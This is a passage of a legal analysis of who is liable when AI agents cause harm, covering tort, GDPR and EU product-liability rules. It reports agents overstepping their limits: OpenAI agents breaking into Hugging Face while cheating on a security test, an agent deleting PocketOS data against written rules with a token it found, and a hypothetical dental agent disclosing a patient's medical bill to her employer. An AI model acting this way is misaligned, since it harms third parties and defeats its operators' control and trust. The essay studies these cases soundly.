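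That does not describe every incident. In July 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. Farrar writes that this surprised their creators. Ferguson's remarks also have no legal force, and his record suggests a limit to them. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed penalising a company merely because customers could use its AI tool to write fake reviews. He would have penalised the company only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would break the law.

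Direct attribution also works poorly where the law requires intent. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the law professor Paul Ohm telling a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws are badly suited to AI agents. The main federal statute applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer. A court could attribute an agent's break-in to its user, but that would not prove that the user intended it. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to presume intent would solve this problem in a claim for damages, but the presumption is much harder to justify as a basis for sending someone to prison.

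In a claim for damages, the routes differ in how much they depend on blaming the supervisor.

| Route to the company | What the injured person must prove | Depends on the supervisor's fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The supervisor was negligent in the course of her work | Yes |
| The company's own negligence | It chose, set up or staffed the agents carelessly | No |
| Non-delegable duty | The AI caused harm the company had a duty to prevent | No |
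| Direct attribution | The act would have been wrongful if the company had done it itself | No |

### The two test cases

The car rental businesses were PocketOS's customers, so their claim would begin with their contracts, which may limit what they can recover. To rely on vicarious liability under English law, they would have to show that someone at PocketOS was careless, perhaps by leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it. Direct attribution would be simpler, because the deletion would count as PocketOS's own act. A careful programmer would not have used a token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume on a guess, so PocketOS would fail Ayres and Balkin's objective standard.

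PocketOS could point to its written rule against destructive commands, but a written rule did not protect the bus company in *Limpus*. The agent was still working on its task, unlike the wine merchant's driver, who had left his. Brinsa adds that the agent broke its instructions but stayed within the access it had been given. The person who started the agent would not be personally liable just for supervising it, but could be liable for their own carelessness. However, English courts seldom let a business recover purely financial losses from another company's employee.

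In the case of the forty agents, the injured person has no contract with the company. To rely on vicarious liability, she must prove that the employee was negligent in approving the action, so her lawyer has a reason to blame the employee even if the real target is the company. The company has a reason to defend the employee, at least until it loses. A court would ask whether a reasonable person in the employee's position would have noticed the danger in thirty seconds. The company may have been negligent instead, for giving the employee too many requests to check.

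Vicarious liability leaves the employee's own liability in place, so the injured person can sue the employer, the employee or both. Under the Restatement, however, the employee is liable only if she breached a duty to the injured person, not just to her employer. Her approval makes that breach easier to establish than a mere failure to notice something on a screen would. But under *Stone v Cartwright*, she would not be liable for the agents' other mistakes simply because the company had assigned the agents to her.

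The company might also try to recover the money from her. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same firm. The firm's insurers compensated the father and then successfully sued the son in the firm's name. British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims without evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct. A company that had given one employee forty agents would have to explain its own part in the accident.

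Direct attribution would let the injured person claim from the company without proving anything about the employee. The employee could still be personally liable if she approved a request that plainly described the harm, but few people would sue her when the company is also liable and has more money.

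## Control divided among developer, deployer and user

When a borrowed worker makes a mistake, a court usually has to hold one of two employers liable, or both. Most AI agents involve at least three parties (the developer, the deployer and the user), and an agent may cause harm that none of them chose.

Suppose a dental practice buys an agent and asks it to get overdue bills paid by Friday. One patient ignores three reminders. The agent finds out where she works and emails her employer a copy of her bill, which lists her treatment.

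| Party | What it knew | What it did not know | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model looks for another route when one fails | That a dentist would use it to collect debts | The model's training |
| Deployer | The agent could search the web and email anyone | How persistent the model was | The list of permitted recipients |
| User | The bills contained medical information | That the agent might write to anyone except patients | The goal, and the agent's access to the bills |

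### Goals and solutions

Reed and colleagues distinguish the user's goal autonomy, which is deciding what an agent should achieve, from the agent's solution autonomy, which is deciding how to achieve it. The practice chose to collect its bills, and the agent chose to do so by writing to the employer. The distinction is harder to draw when an agent splits its task and gives parts of it to other agents, because a step chosen by the first agent, such as writing to the employer, is a goal for an agent that only sends emails.

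Knowledge and control also lie with different parties. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. Deployers, which are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, adapt the models to particular kinds of work. Users understand their business but may never hear about a flaw that the developer has found.

Reed and colleagues give several reasons for this ignorance. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks appear only when the parts work together. These are the hardest to deal with, because the user would have no warning even if every supplier disclosed everything it knew, and each party's choices may have been reasonable.

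One proposal would keep the user primarily responsible but extend regulation to its suppliers. The Senior Managers Regime identifies a responsible person inside a bank but not inside the company that sold the bank its agent. Regulators could reach suppliers through contracts. The Financial Conduct Authority already requires firms to secure information and access from companies that run outsourced services for them, and many suppliers now offer special terms to financial customers. The UK Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier then has to assess itself every year and test how it would cope with a crisis.

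Neither method would help the dental practice much, because it has little bargaining power and its failure would not threaten the financial system. Reed and colleagues also expect suppliers to resist any promise about what an agent will not do, since unexpected behaviour is the risk suppliers find hardest to predict.

### Influence over risk

*Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles* (Soh, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of control. Engineers say that a person controls a machine if her inputs reliably produce the movements she wants. Courts deciding negligence claims are more interested in who could determine the risk of harm. According to Soh, the idea that nobody controls the whole system when each party controls only a part confuses these two meanings.

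In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company gave infected seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. Western Australia then refused potatoes from neighbouring farms as well, and the neighbours lost money. The company had not planted the seed or made the import rule, but it had controlled the experiment that created the risk, and Australia's highest court held that it owed the neighbours a duty of care.

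Powers of supervision can give one party enough control to be held liable for another's wrongdoing. In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held a council vicariously liable for abuse by foster parents. The foster parents ran their own household from day to day, but the council could approve, inspect, supervise and remove them.

On this view, several parties can control a self-driving car at once, and Soh concludes that "in some sense, everyone is a driver". The manufacturer controls the risk of faulty brakes. The software developer decides how thoroughly to test the system and whether to release it, and a taxi operator decides whether to put a safety driver in the car. Even a passenger may have some control. Tesla, for example, let drivers choose how abruptly their cars changed lanes, with "Mad Max" as the most extreme setting.

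Matthias argues that nobody controls a learning machine whose behaviour is unpredictable. Soh's view of the duty of care answers part of this argument, because it requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. A company that knows its software sometimes behaves unexpectedly can foresee that careless testing may hurt someone. This establishes only that the company had to be careful, and Soh accepts that courts still have to work out what a reasonable developer would do.

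### The right people or too many

In the dental example, the test correctly identifies the developer, the deployer and the practice as controllers. It could also include the email provider, the search engine and the company that hosts the model, since each had some influence over the risk. If the law treats all of them as controllers, each may leave the precautions to the others.

Most of these candidates would not be liable in negligence, because a claimant must also prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. The email provider, for example, only delivered an email. Soh therefore expects the main question in most cases to be how the parties should share liability, and suggests asking who had the most control over the risk that led to the harm.

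He illustrates this with *Wright v Lodge* (1993). A driver had carelessly left her broken-down car on the road, and a recklessly driven lorry hit it, spun into the oncoming traffic and killed someone. The court held the lorry driver wholly responsible for the injuries on the other side of the road. In the dental example, the risk was that medical information would reach a stranger, which the deployer could have prevented by limiting the agent to addresses on the patient list. The deployer should therefore probably bear the largest share of the responsibility.

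Proving negligence is a greater difficulty. Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, but only if its cause was under the defendant's exclusive control. Soh thinks this rule could help someone injured by a car whose maker also wrote the driving software. But if three companies built and ran an agent, each can deny having had exclusive control. The victim may then have to prove exactly what went wrong inside a system she has never seen.

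Dividing responsibility by percentage, as the *Benavides* verdict did, can also leave her without full compensation. If the deployer is 60% responsible and bankrupt, she may recover only 40% of her loss. Under joint and several liability, she could claim the full amount from the developer or the practice, and whichever paid would then have to pursue the deployer for its share.

California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still blame one another. Srinivasan (2026) considers what should happen when agents from several developers combine without direct human authorisation. A legislature could make the developers jointly and severally liable or divide liability according to fault. It could also presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is primarily responsible,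 unless that developer proves otherwise. The presumption would give the victim an obvious defendant, but the fault may lie in a badly built agent to which the directing agent passed a task.

### When programmers are in control

A criminal court cannot assign a programmer a percentage of the guilt, so it needs a narrower test. Bo (2024) argues in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* that a programmer controls a risk if she could understand and foresee it, and if preventing it was one of her "functional obligations", the responsibilities that go with her role.

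A badly designed algorithm that fails to recognise pedestrians would normally meet this test. Data mislabelled by someone else would not meet it if the programmer could not have foreseen the error. For hacking, the answer depends on whether the programmer could have foreseen the attack and should have built a safeguard. Bo also says that the programmer's role does not include the dashboard or screen a human uses to supervise the machine. If a pedestrian unforeseeably slips and falls in front of a car that is following the rules, the programmer is not responsible for the death.

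These limits are necessary because a simpler test of causation would cover too many people. Almost everyone who worked on a self-driving car did something without which a particular crash would not have happened. Bo draws on theories that also require the harm to fall within a risk that the defendant created or should have noticed.

The required state of mind depends on the crime. A programmer who should have noticed a substantial risk of death could be guilty of negligent homicide under many national laws, but negligence is not enough for a war crime.

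This test protects junior engineers from blame for decisions they did not make, but it can miss risks that no one's job covers. Uber's software could not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and Uber relied on its operators to watch for them. If the programmers and the operators' trainers all did what their roles required, the danger of combining that software with those operators may have been nobody's responsibility. A manager whose role included checking how the two worked together would be a better defendant, but if the company never created such a role, the company is at fault.

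### Evidence in the agent's design

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for finding human fault when a machine took the harmful step. In its example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say she asked only for a report, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool.

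Their method uses the agent's design as evidence about the people behind it. The goals the developer trained the agent to pursue are evidence of the developer's intent. If the developer rewarded the agent for getting round copyright protection, a court could infer that the developer wanted infringement. If the developer instructed it to maximise users' engagement regardless of the consequences, a court would more likely find recklessness or negligence. The agent's ability to predict a harm is evidence that its developer should have foreseen it. If the agent's records contain warnings about a danger, the developer is in much the same position as a drug company whose own trials revealed a side effect.

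The agent's safeguards are evidence of how careful its makers were. Mukherjee and Chang judge that care with a formula from a 1947 American case. Under this formula, a person is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a filter on the dental agent's emails would cost the deployer £2,000 a year, and without it there is a 10% chance each year of a disclosure causing £50,000 of harm. The expected loss is £5,000 a year, so the deployer would be careless not to install the filter.

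To apportion culpability, Mukherjee and Chang put this evidence into a graph of the causal links between the people, companies and AI systems involved. The graph covers developers, deployers, users and firms that further train a model for a particular purpose.

They suggest that a developer who trains a model on text about a known risk cannot later claim ignorance of it, which could go too far. Developers train large models on much of the internet, which discusses almost every risk, so by this standard they would have foreseen nearly everything. A specific warning in an agent's records is much better evidence of foresight.

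Mukherjee and Chang's position is also in tension with their earlier paper, *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), which argues that human and machine contributions are often impossible to separate. They could reply that a court has to divide responsibility only among humans, so it need not calculate the machine's share. But the court may struggle to decide whether the dental agent wrote to the employer because of its training or because of the Friday deadline. The evidence about safeguards avoids this difficulty, since a court can see that a filter was missing without knowing why the agent acted.

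### Purposes and means

European data protection law already has a test for shared control. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides the "purposes and means" of processing personal data is the controller and must ensure the processing is lawful. Reed and colleagues argue that choosing to use an AI agent is a decision about means, so a controller cannot blame the agent for what it does with the data.

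The Dutch tax authority tried a similar defence after its software marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that it had not properly understood the model. The data protection regulator rejected the argument, because an authority that uses such a system is responsible for acting on its results.

Two organisations can be joint controllers. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a German online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they did not click it or have a Facebook account. The EU's Court of Justice held that the shop could be a joint controller with Facebook of the collection and transmission of the data, because embedding the button had made both possible. The shop was not a controller of what Facebook did with the data afterwards.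 The court applied the GDPR's predecessor, which defined a controller in much the same way.

Dividing responsibility by stages works well if the stages are known in advance, as they were with the "Like" button, which did the same thing every time. The dental agent added a stage when it wrote to the employer. On the reasoning of Reed and colleagues, the practice is the controller of that stage too, although it knew less about the model than the other parties did. A deployer that only follows the practice's instructions is a "processor", with narrower duties, but it becomes a controller if it decides to use the bills for its own purposes, such as improving its product.

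The GDPR's rule on compensation partly makes up for this. A controller or processor responsible for any part of the damage may have to pay for all of it, and can then recover the others' shares from them. A controller involved in the processing avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible. The patient can therefore sue the practice and leave it to seek the supplier's share. She can also claim for distress, which many other liability rules do not cover.

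### Products that stay within their maker's control

The EU's new rules on defective products use a different test, which depends on who can still change the product. The EU has had such rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

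Under the old rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does. This rule suits AI agents because a deployer can change an agent's instructions, tools or model long after selling it.

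The developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from either. The directive does not make the user liable just for using the product.

EU countries must apply the directive from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date, but some will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's consultation on its draft law ended on 12 November and that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so people injured in Austria may have to rely on the older law for a time.

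The directive also covers only some kinds of damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive covers damage to private property and the loss of data that nobody uses professionally. The dental patient could claim for a medically recognised psychological injury but not for embarrassment.

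The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with AI agents. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to bring it back.

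### One company in every role

When an OpenAI agent entered Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, because it had trained the model, built the agent and set the task. Although one company held all three roles, the incident still raised the question of who was legally responsible for a step that no human had ordered.

A negligence claim would be simpler than in the dental example. OpenAI decided what to test, how to isolate the agent and when to stop it, so on Soh's view it controlled the risk. Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals, and a company testing its own agent has probably not put a product on the market.

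The White House wants lawsuits, rather than new rules, to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt American law covers agents that act outside their instructions. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts that regard the technology as socially useful are unlikely to hold AI companies liable without fault. Plaintiffs would have to show that a company was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its system, and standards of reasonable care are still developing.

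Some lawyers think existing law is adequate. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, discuss the argument in a Stanford paper that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, thinks essential gaps remain, especially for model developers. Developers are well placed to avoid liability when control is divided, because other companies' decisions come between the model and the harm. A developer can say, perhaps correctly, that the deployer gave the agent too much access and the user gave it a poor goal.

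The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make it harder for developers to rely on that distance. It would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026.

A rule like this would suit the Hugging Face incident, where the victim was an outsider and the developer made every important decision. It would suit the dental example less well, because the developer never intended its model to send a patient's bill to her employer and the deployer could have prevented this more cheaply. If the developer had to pay everything and could not recover a share, the deployer would have less reason to install the filter. The developer might respond by selling only to deployers that accept strict conditions, which would restore some of that incentive.

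### The two test cases

On Soh's test, at least four companies influenced the risk at PocketOS. Anthropic shaped the model's tendency to guess, Cursor's maker decided which commands the agent could run, PocketOS left a powerful token within the agent's reach, and Railway let the deletion take effect immediately. The loss was possible because one mistaken command could destroy both the data and its backups. Railway and PocketOS had the most influence over that risk, so they should probably bear most of the loss, though their contract may allocate it differently.

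Under Mukherjee and Chang's method, the written rules against destructive commands would count against the companies that wrote them. The rules are evidence that Cursor's maker and PocketOS foresaw the danger, and the agent's ability to run the command anyway is evidence of weak safeguards. The car rental businesses would get no compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because they are companies and used the data professionally. If the GDPR applied, the drivers whose bookings disappeared might have a claim, because it protects personal data against accidental loss.

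The employee with forty agents had some control over the risk because she could refuse the harmful request. Under the reasoning in *Armes*, powers of approval and supervision are a form of control, but the defendant was the council, not the social workers who visited the foster parents. The employer decided how many agents the employee would watch, and the deployer designed the requests and could have made the dangerous ones stand out. Both had more influence over the risk than she did, unless the request plainly described the harm.

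If the action breached someone's privacy, the company, not the employee, would be the controller. If it physically injured someone, the firm that sold the agents could be liable under the Product Liability Directive, provided the agents were defective. The injured person could argue that an agent is defective if it is safe only when a human checks every request and the seller could foresee that customers would not allow enough time for those checks. The company's poor supervision would not reduce the seller's liability to the injured person, though the seller might later recover part of the money from the company. Under the SAFE AI Act, the developer might argue that the action was not "unintended", because a human had approved it.
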